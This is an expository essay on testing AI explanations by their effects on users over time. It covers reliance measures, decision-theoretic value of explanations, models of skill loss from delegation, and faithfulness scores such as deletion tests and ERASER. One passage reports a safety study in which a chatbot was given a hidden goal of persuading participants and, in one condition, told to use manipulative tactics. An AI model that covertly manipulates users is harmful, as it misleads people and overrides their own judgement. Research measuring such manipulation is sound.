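# Testing AI Explanations by Their Effects on Users over Time

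## Explanations, reliance and two ways of testing

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that builds AI systems able to give reasons for their outputs. An explanation is information that accompanies an AI output to show why the system produced it or why a person should believe it. The usual setting is a decision in medicine, lending or hiring where the AI makes a recommendation and a person decides. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes several disciplines that want different things from the field. Machine-learning researchers design the methods and mostly score them by calculation, while human-computer interaction researchers care more about what users understand and trust.

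Researchers usually judge an explanation at a single moment, by computing a score for it or by showing it to people and recording their reactions. But people who work with AI advice may see it hundreds of times, and some possible harms, such as a habit of accepting wrong advice or the slow loss of a skill, would appear only over time. It is an open question whether the usual tests miss these harms, and answering it requires a few terms that the literature often uses loosely.

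### Kinds of explanation

Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, had physicians read chest X-rays with an AI system that suggested diagnoses such as pneumonia. The experiment included 220 physicians, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*. The system explained its advice either by pointing to an area of the image or by showing similar images from earlier exams.

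A marked area often shows a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a lab value) by its influence on the output. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists the main ways to compute one. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. LIME fits a simple model to the AI's behaviour around one case. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to average how much the output changes when a feature is added to each possible combination of the others. The result is a ranking or a heat map of influence, but the doctor still has to work out why a pale patch over the left lung should count towards pneumonia.

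Explanations that show similar cases take less skill to understand. *Comparables XAI* (2026) points out that attributions, plots and logical rules require numeracy and some practice with graphs, whereas anyone can compare a new case with an old one. However, a case that resembles the patient's did not necessarily shape the AI's answer, and separate methods find the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

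*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes counterfactual explanations as addressing "why not" questions by showing how the decision could have come out differently. For example, the system would not have suggested pneumonia if the patient's temperature had been 37 degrees instead of 39. One standard method searches for the altered input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term is small when the model's output f(x′) is close to the desired output y′, the second is small when x′ is close to the real input x, and λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

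The last kind of explanation is the written rationale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares two ways to produce one. In the first, researchers compute an attribution for a passage of text and insert the most influential pieces into fixed sentences, which report only the attribution's results. In the second, the language model writes its own account. That account isn't tied to an attribution, so its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output) has to be assessed separately.

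An explanation can also be right or wrong about the patient, whether or not the diagnosis is correct. For example, it may accurately describe a shadow on the lung while the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations for medical images and found that correct explanations led people to agree with the AI even when it was wrong.

All of these forms are familiar in medicine. According to *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, physicians' own explanations include past cases, analogies, logical arguments and highlighted images. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* reviews studies in which health professionals were most interested in local explanations, which cover a single decision, and less in global ones, which cover how the model works in general. They wanted to know which features affected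 the output, how certain it was and what similar cases looked like.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) follows John Lee and Katrina See's work on automation in defining it as the belief that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's advice, which researchers can observe directly. For yes-or-no decisions, they count how often people follow the AI. For numerical estimates, they can compute the weight of advice. A doctor who first puts a risk at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has moved half of the way towards the AI's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.5.

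Studies often confuse trust with reliance. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of two experiments from 2019. In one, heat maps and examples raised people's "trust" in a system that spotted fake hotel reviews, measured as the share of its predictions they followed. In the other, showing people how a university admissions algorithm worked did not change their "trust", measured by a survey. These results do not conflict, because the first experiment measured people's behavior and the second measured their attitudes.

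The attitude predicts the behaviour, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain the gap with the everyday example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Self-reports can also miss effects on performance. Prinster and Mahmood found that the type of explanation affected how well physicians diagnosed, but had no significant effect on their confidence or on how useful they thought the AI was.

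Users can rely on a system too little or too much. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, perhaps because the system made a mistake last week. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) count both accepting a wrong output and delegating tasks the system should not do as overreliance. They distinguish both from overdependence, a long-term pattern of letting the system do what one could do oneself. The distinction matters for skills because a doctor who never reads X-rays alone could lose the ability to do so, even without ever accepting a wrong diagnosis.

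Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is not always possible. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is either to always follow its advice or to never follow it, depending on whether the AI performs better than the person on average. Judging case by case helps only when the person can recognise some of the errors.

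### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI advises on whether pneumonia is present in each of 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice arrives at the right answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
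| Correct decisions (of 100) | 64 + 12 = 76 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Correct decisions if the AI's accuracy falls to 50% | 40 + 30 = 70 | 47.5 + 10 = 57.5 |

These explanations mainly made users more likely to follow the AI, which they now do in 92 cases, up from 72. Correct decisions rise from 76 to 80, so the explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But overreliance, the share of wrong advice that users follow, doubles from 40% to 80%.

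*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for separating compliance from judgement. Let p be the AI's accuracy and A the share of its advice that a user follows. A user who cannot tell right advice from wrong will on average be correct in A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p) of cases. If the AI is right 80% of the time, such a user gets 63.2 decisions out of 100 right by following 72% of the advice, and 75.2 by following 92%. The users without explanations got 12.8 more decisions right than this baseline, while those with explanations got only 4.8 more. The users with explanations made 80 correct decisions, the same number they would have made by accepting all the advice.

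The gain also lasts only while the AI's accuracy stays above roughly 73%, assuming users' habits don't change. If accuracy fell to 50%, which might happen if a hospital changed its scanners, users with explanations would make 57.5 correct decisions on average, compared with 70 for users without them.

Real users might notice the decline and adjust. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI and too little on less skilled AI, so habits are probably not fixed. It is harder to say whether people used to persuasive explanations would adjust as quickly. Researchers would have to follow the same users through the change to find out, because averages from one period are not enough.

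Experiments show milder versions of the pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference is well within chance, so the improvement came from cases where the advice was right. Overreliance did not clearly grow, but people got no better at catching errors either. *Proto-Caps* describes a small test with six radiologists whose results are closer to the invented figures. Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy when the model was right and tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when the model was wrong, but six readers are too few to estimate the size of the effect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzes an earlier experiment with several explanation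 designs and separates the two sources of loss. Participants lost little by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, but a good deal by following it in the wrong cases.

The table leaves out what the users would have decided alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again, and they count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Their two measures are the share of initially wrong decisions that people correct after right advice, and the share of initially right decisions that they keep despite wrong advice. If a doctor misses a tumour, the AI misses it too and the doctor sticks to the original reading, the simpler count includes this as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the advice changed nothing.

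Both approaches are widely used. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, ten of which used the simple count and ten Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The other two measured whether the AI's influence improved or worsened the person's own judgement. In 20 of the 22, participants decided before seeing the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions involve no such first step, and that a first answer may anchor the second. Requiring an answer first is also a known technique for making people think before they accept advice, so the measurement may reduce the overreliance it is meant to detect.

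### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 researchers had little agreement on how to evaluate explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that existing practice relied on "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher calculates a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features a model uses. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special training, a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what would have to change for the output to differ. Application-grounded evaluation studies real users doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a diagnostic system. Doshi-Velez and Kim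 want the comparison to include how well human-written explanations help other people do the same task.

More realistic tests cost more, but Doshi-Velez and Kim did not think the cheaper ones could replace them on their own. They thought a calculated score was most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question, and they listed which scores suit which real applications as an open problem.

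The scheme does not take time into account. Evaluating a doctor's diagnoses on one afternoon and evaluating them over a year would both count as application-grounded. However, one of its examples does measure an effect after use, where researchers evaluate a system that gives homework hints by how well students do on a later test.

### Static and interactive evaluation

A static evaluation tests fixed inputs and outputs, or a person's response to them at one moment. An interactive evaluation follows exchanges between user and system over several turns or occasions and measures their effect on the user. It is meant to detect interaction harms, the harmful changes that repeated use can cause in someone's behaviour, beliefs or skills. For example, every heat map a doctor sees in a year could be acceptable on its own, yet the doctor could end the year checking the system's output less. Critics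 argue that static evaluations cannot detect such harms.

Having human participants does not make a test interactive. If 200 doctors each judge one X-ray with a heat map and rate how helpful the heat map was, the study is static, however realistic the X-ray. A simulation with no human participants can be interactive if the simulated user responds and changes over many exchanges and researchers check the results against real people. Records of past use can also serve if they let researchers trace how behaviour developed. Raees and Papangelis found that most of the experiments they reviewed measured reliance separately for each interaction, and they describe its development over time as under-explored.

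Interactive evaluation is different from interactive explanations, which are explanations that a user can question. Mohseni and colleagues sketch an interface where the user sends queries and gets predictions and explanations back. The doctor might ask whether the system would still suggest pneumonia without the shadow at the lower left. A one-off rating of that interface would still be a static test. A study that followed doctors for months as they used an ordinary heat map would be an interactive test, even though the explanation itself is fixed. Being able to ask questions doesn't guarantee better decisions. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, summarised by Schoeffer and colleagues, interactive explanations could make the AI seem more useful, but they brought limited improvement in performance and may have reinforced people's existing biases.

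## Theoretical arguments for testing explanations in use

Two lines of argument support the view that researchers should judge AI systems by their effects on users. One comes from chatbot safety researchers, who worry about harms that build up over long use but say little about explanations. The other comes from decision theory and deals with explanations directly, but it treats each decision separately and so leaves out effects that develop over time.

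### Three criticisms of static tests

Critics complain that current safety tests for language models are static, since a typical test grades a single reply to a single prompt. Someone who consults an AI companion every evening could gradually stop asking friends for advice, even though every reply would pass the test.

Another complaint is that the tests produce one score for all users, based on prompts written by researchers or crowdworkers. But users differ in expertise, language and state of mind, and a model may answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking.

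The critics also say that the tests lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are supposed to measure. A test for illegal content only needs to classify the content correctly. The harm of manipulation, however, lies in its effect on a person, and finding manipulative language in a reply with a classifier doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Some direct evidence now supports this last complaint. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health, discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, then gave their view again and decided whether to commit money in line with it. The model had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side, and in one of two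 conditions it was also told to use manipulative tactics. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

Counting manipulative phrases would therefore have been a poor way to measure the model's influence. It is less clear what the result shows about manipulation itself, because the outcome measure included every change of mind, and some participants may have been persuaded by a good argument. The effects also differed between countries and between topics, which supports the objection to assuming a universal user.

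Scores for a model working alone can also mislead about how well it performs in use. *ChatBench* (2025) compares the accuracy of models answering questions alone with that of people who use them. On free-text questions, GPT-4o alone beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points, but the gap shrank to about 5 points among people who answered first and then consulted the model.

Of the three complaints, only the one about static tests concerns time. An hour-long experiment can fully address the other two if it measures an effect on several kinds of people. Evidence that model-only scores mislead supports running experiments with users, but does not by itself justify long ones.

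### How harm could build up

The critics describe three ways harm could grow with use. Small effects could compound. A hiring tool that slightly favours one kind of candidate changes little in a single ranking, but a recruiter who sees hundreds of its rankings may come to favour the same kind of candidate. Psychological dynamics could also form. For example, warm replies that seem harmless in one conversation could lead to attachment or dependence over many. Finally, some behaviour may appear only after several turns, so a single-prompt test would miss it.

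The claim that some behaviours first appear later in a conversation is the easiest to check. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four AI systems. They tracked 14 kinds of human-like behaviour in the replies, such as expressing feelings or claiming to have a body. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came in turns two to five.

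A single-turn test would have missed those cases, but the figure does not show that the behaviour builds up. If a behaviour had the same 30% chance of occurring in every turn, about 64% of its first appearances would still come after the first turn, because there are four later turns. A better sign of build-up is that human-like behaviour was more common right after a reply that contained some. This could partly reflect the topic, since conversations about friendship and life coaching had more of the behaviour in general.

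Five-turn conversations are also too short to show much about compounding or dependence, which are supposed to take weeks or months.

The critics concede that once experiments with people have tied a model's behaviour to a real harm, counting that behaviour becomes a valid test, and it costs less than further experiments. The study of human-like behaviour establishes part of such a link. In it, 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to show either a lot of human-like behaviour or very little. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants rated the first version 4 on average and the second 3.25. A developer can now count the behaviours and have some idea of how human the system will seem to users. But seeming human is not a harm in itself, and testing whether that impression leads to dependence would need a separate experiment.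 For manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues had hoped to find a link strong enough to let developers screen models before release, but their results do not provide one.

### From chatbots to explanations

The critics are mostly thinking of chatbots and AI companions. Their argument applies to a heat map on a doctor's screen only if several further premises hold.

One assumption is that tests of explanations neglect users, and this seems safe. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, and some of the 18,254 papers may never have claimed to help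 users. Still, the true share would have to be many times higher to undermine the assumption.

Testing explanations over a long period is useful only when the same person sees them repeatedly, as a radiologist does. It would add little for a loan applicant who receives one letter explaining a refusal.

The most doubtful premise seems to be that the effect changes with use. Suppose a heat map makes doctors accept more wrong advice, by the same amount on the first day as on the two-hundredth. The harm would be serious, but a one-day experiment would find it. Long tests are worth running only if the effect grows, reverses or first appears after a delay, for instance because doctors stop checking the image once the heat map has looked right fifty times.

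Finally, the explanation itself has to contribute to the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues list cognitive deskilling among the risks of overreliance on language models, but a person could also lose a skill by following advice that comes with no explanation. To attribute an effect to the explanation, researchers have to compare long-term use of the same AI with and without explanations.

The argument also transfers better to some forms of explanation than to others. It is strongest for written rationales in a dialogue, such as when a chatbot defends its advice, because small effects could compound, users could become emotionally attached to the chatbot, and new behaviour could appear in later turns. Small effects could also compound with feature attributions such as heat maps, but the other two mechanisms don't carry over. It is hard to imagine a user becoming emotionally attached to a heat map,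 and a fixed image has no later turns in which new behaviour could appear.

### The value of an explanation in one decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) argue that researchers treat explanations as ends in themselves. They say researchers check explanations for internal properties, such as how closely they match the model, without specifying which decision the explanations should improve. Hullman and colleagues propose defining the decision first and then measuring an explanation by how much it improves people's decisions.

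They define a decision problem as a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a probability for each state, and a utility function u(a, s) that scores action a when the true state is s. The decision-maker sees a signal, which can include the features x of the case, the model's prediction ŷ and the explanation z. A decision task consists of the decision problem and the joint distribution of signals and states, which describes how often each signal occurs with each state.

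An invented case shows how this works. A doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy, and 40% of the patients have the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Leaving the patient alone scores 0.5 either way. Someone who knows only the 40% figure would average 0.4 by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so the best available score is 0.5. Hullman and colleagues call this the rational baseline:

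R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

Now suppose a signal, such as an X-ray, splits the patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% risk and one with a 10% risk. The best policy is to order a biopsy in the high-risk group, for an average of 0.7, and to leave the others alone, for 0.5. The overall average is 0.6. This is the rational benchmark, the score of an ideal reasoner who sees the signal v, knows exactly what it implies and always picks the best action:

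R(V) = E_v[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]]

The value of information is the benchmark minus the baseline, here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. No one with only this signal can gain more than that over the baseline, however good the display.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Most explanation methods compute z from the features and the prediction. Proposition 1 of Hullman and colleagues states that such an explanation has no value for an ideal reasoner who already has both:

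R(X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z) = R(X ∪ Ŷ)

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without looking at the true state, then A is at least as useful as B in every decision. Economists call B a garbling of A. An ideal reasoner who has the features x and the prediction ŷ can work out the explanation z, so adding z does not improve their decisions. By the same logic, the prediction is a garbling of the features, and an ideal reasoner with the features would not need the AI.

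The proposition assumes that the reasoner has all the information the model has. If the AI used a blood value that never reached the doctor, an explanation that mentioned it could give the doctor new information. Otherwise, an explanation computed in this way can help only because people are not ideal reasoners, and anyone who expects it to help should be able to say which human limit it addresses.

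Hullman and colleagues describe a few such limits. A misinformed person has an imprecise understanding of what the features imply. A doctor, for example, may not be able to turn an X-ray into a probability, and a list of influential features could make that easier. A misoptimising person knows the probabilities but chooses erratically, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation could help this person judge whether the AI is right in a given case and rely on it accordingly. The person would probably take a shortcut and check whether the highlighted features are the ones they would have looked at anyway. This check is only as good as the person's own idea of what matters, which suggests that an explanation could persuade someone of a wrong answer by pointing to familiar features.

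Someone who knows nothing about the subject or the AI's record has no basis for such a check. Only an explanation that gives direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is correct, could help this person. The decision-theoretic argument is therefore also a reason to distrust tests that treat all users as alike, since the same heat map may be useful to a radiologist but not to a layperson.

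### Three measures of value

Hullman and colleagues build three measures from these pieces. The theoretic value is how much better an ideal reasoner does with the features than with only the overall probabilities, R(X) − R(∅). In the biopsy case it is 0.1. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this upper bound depends on the task and stays the same whichever explanation method researchers try. Researchers can therefore check it before running an expensive study. If even an ideal reasoner would gain little from looking at individual cases, researchers cannot use the task to tell whether an explanation is any good.

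The human-complementary value measures how much of this people have not already found. It is how much better an ideal reasoner does with both the features and people's own judgements than with the judgements alone. Suppose doctors working alone order biopsies for half the patients, and 54% of those patients have the disease, compared with 26% of the rest. Their average is 0.52, and an ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better than copy them. If the doctors know nothing beyond what is in the signal, the complementary value is 0.6 − 0.52 = 0.08.

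The two measures can differ widely. In an example about house prices, Hullman and colleagues calculate that knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material could cut an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. For a reasoner who already had people's own price estimates, the same facts would cut the error by only 9 points, because the estimates reflected much of that information.

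An explanation's behavioural value is the causal effect of showing it to real people. Researchers estimate this effect by comparing users who have the explanation with users who have everything but the explanation. If users in the biopsy case score 0.53 without the explanation and 0.55 with it, its behavioural value is 0.02.

| Decision-maker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner who knows only the 40% figure | 0.50 |
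| Doctors alone | 0.52 |
| Users with the AI but no explanation | 0.53 |
| Users with the AI and the explanation | 0.55 |
| Ideal reasoner with the signal | 0.60 |

On this ladder, users without the explanation were 0.07 short of the best possible score, so the 0.02 improvement closed less than a third of the gap. A study that reported only "a significant improvement" would hide this. The behavioural value can also be negative, if the explanation leads people to worse decisions, or exceed the theoretic value. For example, if users had scored 0.42 without the explanation, worse than never ordering a biopsy, and 0.55 with it, its behavioural value would be 0.13.

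Hullman and colleagues also apply the framework to real chest X-rays. The decision is again whether to order an invasive procedure, this time for suspected heart trouble, and doing nothing again scores 0.5. The theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly 25% of that baseline, so there is a fair amount to gain from reading the images well. The researchers inferred disease from two blood tests and produced the "human" decisions by applying a rule to findings in radiologists' reports. They report no behavioural value because no doctor saw an explanation.

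Calculating the benchmark also poses a practical difficulty. Each X-ray is unique, so an ideal reasoner fitted to the data would memorise the right answer for every image. To prevent this, the researchers group similar images and calculate the benchmark for the groups. But doctors look at the image itself and may see more in it than the grouping preserves, so a doctor could in principle beat the supposed upper bound. Hullman and colleagues respond that user studies should show participants the same grouped information, which would make the comparison fair but the task less like medical practice.

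The results also depend on the utilities. If leaving a patient alone scored 0.75 in the invented case, even a 70% risk would not justify a biopsy, and the same signal would be worth nothing. If it scored 0.2, the signal would be worth 0.05. When the right utilities are in dispute, Hullman and colleagues suggest calculating the value for a family of them and reporting the worst case. In her essay, Hullman adds that participants have to know how the researchers will score them, which studies often neglect to tell them. Doctors who think a missed disease is far worse than a needless biopsy will order many biopsies and score badly on a scale that treats the two errors alike, even if they understood the explanation perfectly.

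Some decisions don't fit the framework at all. Hullman and colleagues give the example of investing in unusual start-ups, where past cases may be no guide to the future. This is less of a concern for routine medical or lending decisions. For those, the framework meets the demand that critics of static tests call construct validity, and it does so with a measure that has units.

### Adding time

All three measures describe a single decision, or an average over decisions by people who stay the same. They leave out users who learn from the explanations or forget how to manage without them. To cover such effects, the framework needs a description of the user that carries over from one case to the next, such as a level of skill or a habit of checking. It also needs a rule for how each use changes that skill or habit, and a score that adds up results over the whole period, including the cases that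 the user handles alone.

Suppose the explanations in the biopsy case keep adding 0.02 per decision, but after a year doctors who have used them score 0.03 lower than their colleagues whenever the AI is unavailable. If the AI is unavailable in a tenth of cases, the explanations still have a net benefit of 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.015 per case. That benefit falls to zero if the AI is unavailable in 40% of cases. A one-day study would find a gain of 0.02 regardless of how often the AI is unavailable.

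Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse a version in which the human learns. Their AI chooses which test results a doctor will consider, which is not an explanation in the usual sense. The doctor interprets the results, perhaps wrongly, and learns from experience. The AI tries to minimise the doctor's total error over time, Σ δᵗ MSE(Aₜ, hₜ), where Aₜ is the set of tests it selects in round t, hₜ is the doctor's current belief about what each test means, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rounds.

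In their example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its true weight to the error, and including it adds the square of the difference between its true weight and the doctor's belief. For one patient, the best choice is to show only tests 2 and 3, which gives an error of 0.0925. Showing all three gives 0.2525 because the doctor badly overrates test 1. But if the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, the error for each later patient is zero with all three tests and 0.09 with only tests 2 and 3. Over three patients, the total error is 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.2725 with only two. Researchers who chose between these displays in a single-decision study would therefore pick the one with the larger total error over three patients.

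Noti and colleagues prove that if test results are independent, the AI can always do best by showing the same set of tests every time. Real test results are often correlated, and Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) prove in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* that a fixed selection can then do arbitrarily badly. The best policy in that case is to start with varied tests, so that the person learns what each one means, and then settle on one set. What a person should see may therefore depend on how long they have been using the system.

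In these models use only makes people better. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, add the possibility of decline. They track a person's skill θ and the share p of tasks that the person hands over to an AI with skill θₐ, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Skill grows with the tasks people do themselves and decays with those they delegate, at a rate set by Δ. Delegation rises while the person's error working alone, (1 − θ)², is larger than the AI's. κ sets how fast people adjust.

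Because p changes, the model has two stable outcomes, one with high skill and no delegation and another with low skill and full delegation. If p were fixed, everyone would settle at a single level of skill. With Δ = 2, an AI skill of 0.5 and a person who starts at the same skill, the dividing line is delegating one third of tasks. Someone who starts by delegating 30% ends up highly skilled, while someone who starts at 40% ends up delegating everything. A performance test on the first day would not distinguish these two people, because each is as skilled as the AI and it makes no difference who does which task.

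Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI will, from some point on, do worse than if they had never used it, even if the AI helped at first. The proof optimistically assumes that people who work alone approach perfect performance with practice, and so eventually overtake any imperfect AI. If people can't catch up with the AI however much they practise, the proof no longer applies, and the remaining harm is the loss of independent skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) proves that more AI assistance shifts the long-run distribution of skill downwards, but its model nearly assumes this result, because assistance replaces effort one for one and effort maintains skill. Nobody has fitted either model to the behaviour of real users of explanations. The models show that a short test could miss a large harm, but not how often this happens.

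Explanations could make users more skilled or more dependent on the AI. In one variant of Huang and Vishnoi's model, people learn something from the AI's output even when they delegate, with strength β. The low-skill outcome then rises from zero to βθₐ/(β + Δ), which is 0.25 if β equals Δ and the AI's skill, θₐ, is 0.5. An explanation that teaches users would raise β. In another variant, people overestimate the AI and more of them end up dependent, so an explanation that makes the AI look better than it is would increase dependence. There is some evidence that an explanation's design affects learning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 628 people in which explanations of how the AI's choice differed from a person's likely choice improved later independent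 decisions more than one-sided justifications did.

To find out how an explanation changes users' skill and reliance, researchers need measurements that a study of one assisted decision does not collect. Huang and Vishnoi suggest recording the share of tasks people delegate over time and occasionally giving them tasks they must do alone, so that researchers can estimate the two separately as both change.

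## Scores computed without users

Since so few explainability papers report a study with people, most claims that one explanation method beats another probably rest on computed scores. These scores mainly measure faithfulness, usually by altering the input and recording how the model's output changes. They are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but they can't detect overreliance or the loss of a skill, because nobody uses the explanation during the test. They would still be useful substitutes for user studies if explanations with better scores also helped people more, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

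### Removing inputs

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposes two tests for heat maps, deletion and insertion. In the deletion test, the researcher removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and after each removal records the probability the model gives to its original answer. If the model relied on those pixels, the probability should fall quickly. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed, so a lower score is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better.

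The same procedure works for a table of medical data. In an invented example, a model gives a patient a pneumonia score of 0.90, the sum of contributions from age (0.40), a shadow on the X-ray (0.30), fever (0.15) and cough (0.05). Explanation A ranks the inputs in that order. Explanation B puts the shadow first, then fever, age and cough. To remove an input, the researcher must replace it with another value, most simply zero. Under explanation A, removing age lowers the score to 0.50, removing the shadow as well lowers it to 0.20, and so on. If straight lines join the points, the area under them is 0.30 for A and 0.39 for B, so A scores better because its area is smaller.

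However, an age of zero makes little sense for an adult, and the researcher could reasonably use the average patient's values instead. If age adds 0.35 to the average patient's score and each of the other inputs adds 0.05, replacing this patient's age lowers the score by only 0.05, while replacing the shadow lowers it by 0.25.

| Inputs removed | A, replaced by zero | B, replaced by zero | A, replaced by average | B, replaced by average |
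|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

When average values are the replacements, B scores better. Neither explanation is wrong, since A shows what the score consists of and B shows what sets this patient apart from the average one. But a researcher who reports a single deletion score has, perhaps without noticing, chosen between them by choosing a replacement value. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeat a general form of this objection, that removal tests favour explanation methods that use the same replacement value internally. RISE may benefit in this way, because it builds its maps by dimming random groups of pixels to zero and its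 deletion test also sets pixels to a constant.

There doesn't seem to be a neutral value for images either. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if a researcher restores an oval patch of an image on a plain background, the model may classify the patch as a balloon. They therefore use a blurred background for insertion, but they reject blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

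The shape of the map also affects its scores. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) found in *Making Sense of Dependence* that deletion scores improve as a map becomes sharper, while insertion scores improve as it becomes more spread out. They think this explains why RISE does so well on insertion and their own method on deletion.

One response is to decide first which question the explanation should answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), note that researchers disagree about what heat maps are for, and propose separate scores for different questions. One score is for contrasts, such as why the model chose "sports car" rather than "convertible". In the pneumonia example, A and B would be scored on different tests. The researchers also tried several replacement values, including blur and random noise.

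### Highlighted text and human annotations

For text, the usual scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight the passages supporting their answers. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives to its answer j after reading the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. The two scores are

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

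sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

A model might be 90% confident that a film review is positive. Without the words the explanation highlights, its confidence drops to 35%, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those words, its confidence is 80%, so sufficiency is 0.10. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency.

An explanation could do well on both scores by highlighting nearly everything. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues therefore remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also report the same figures for randomly ranked words, which is useful because the scores depend a lot on the model.

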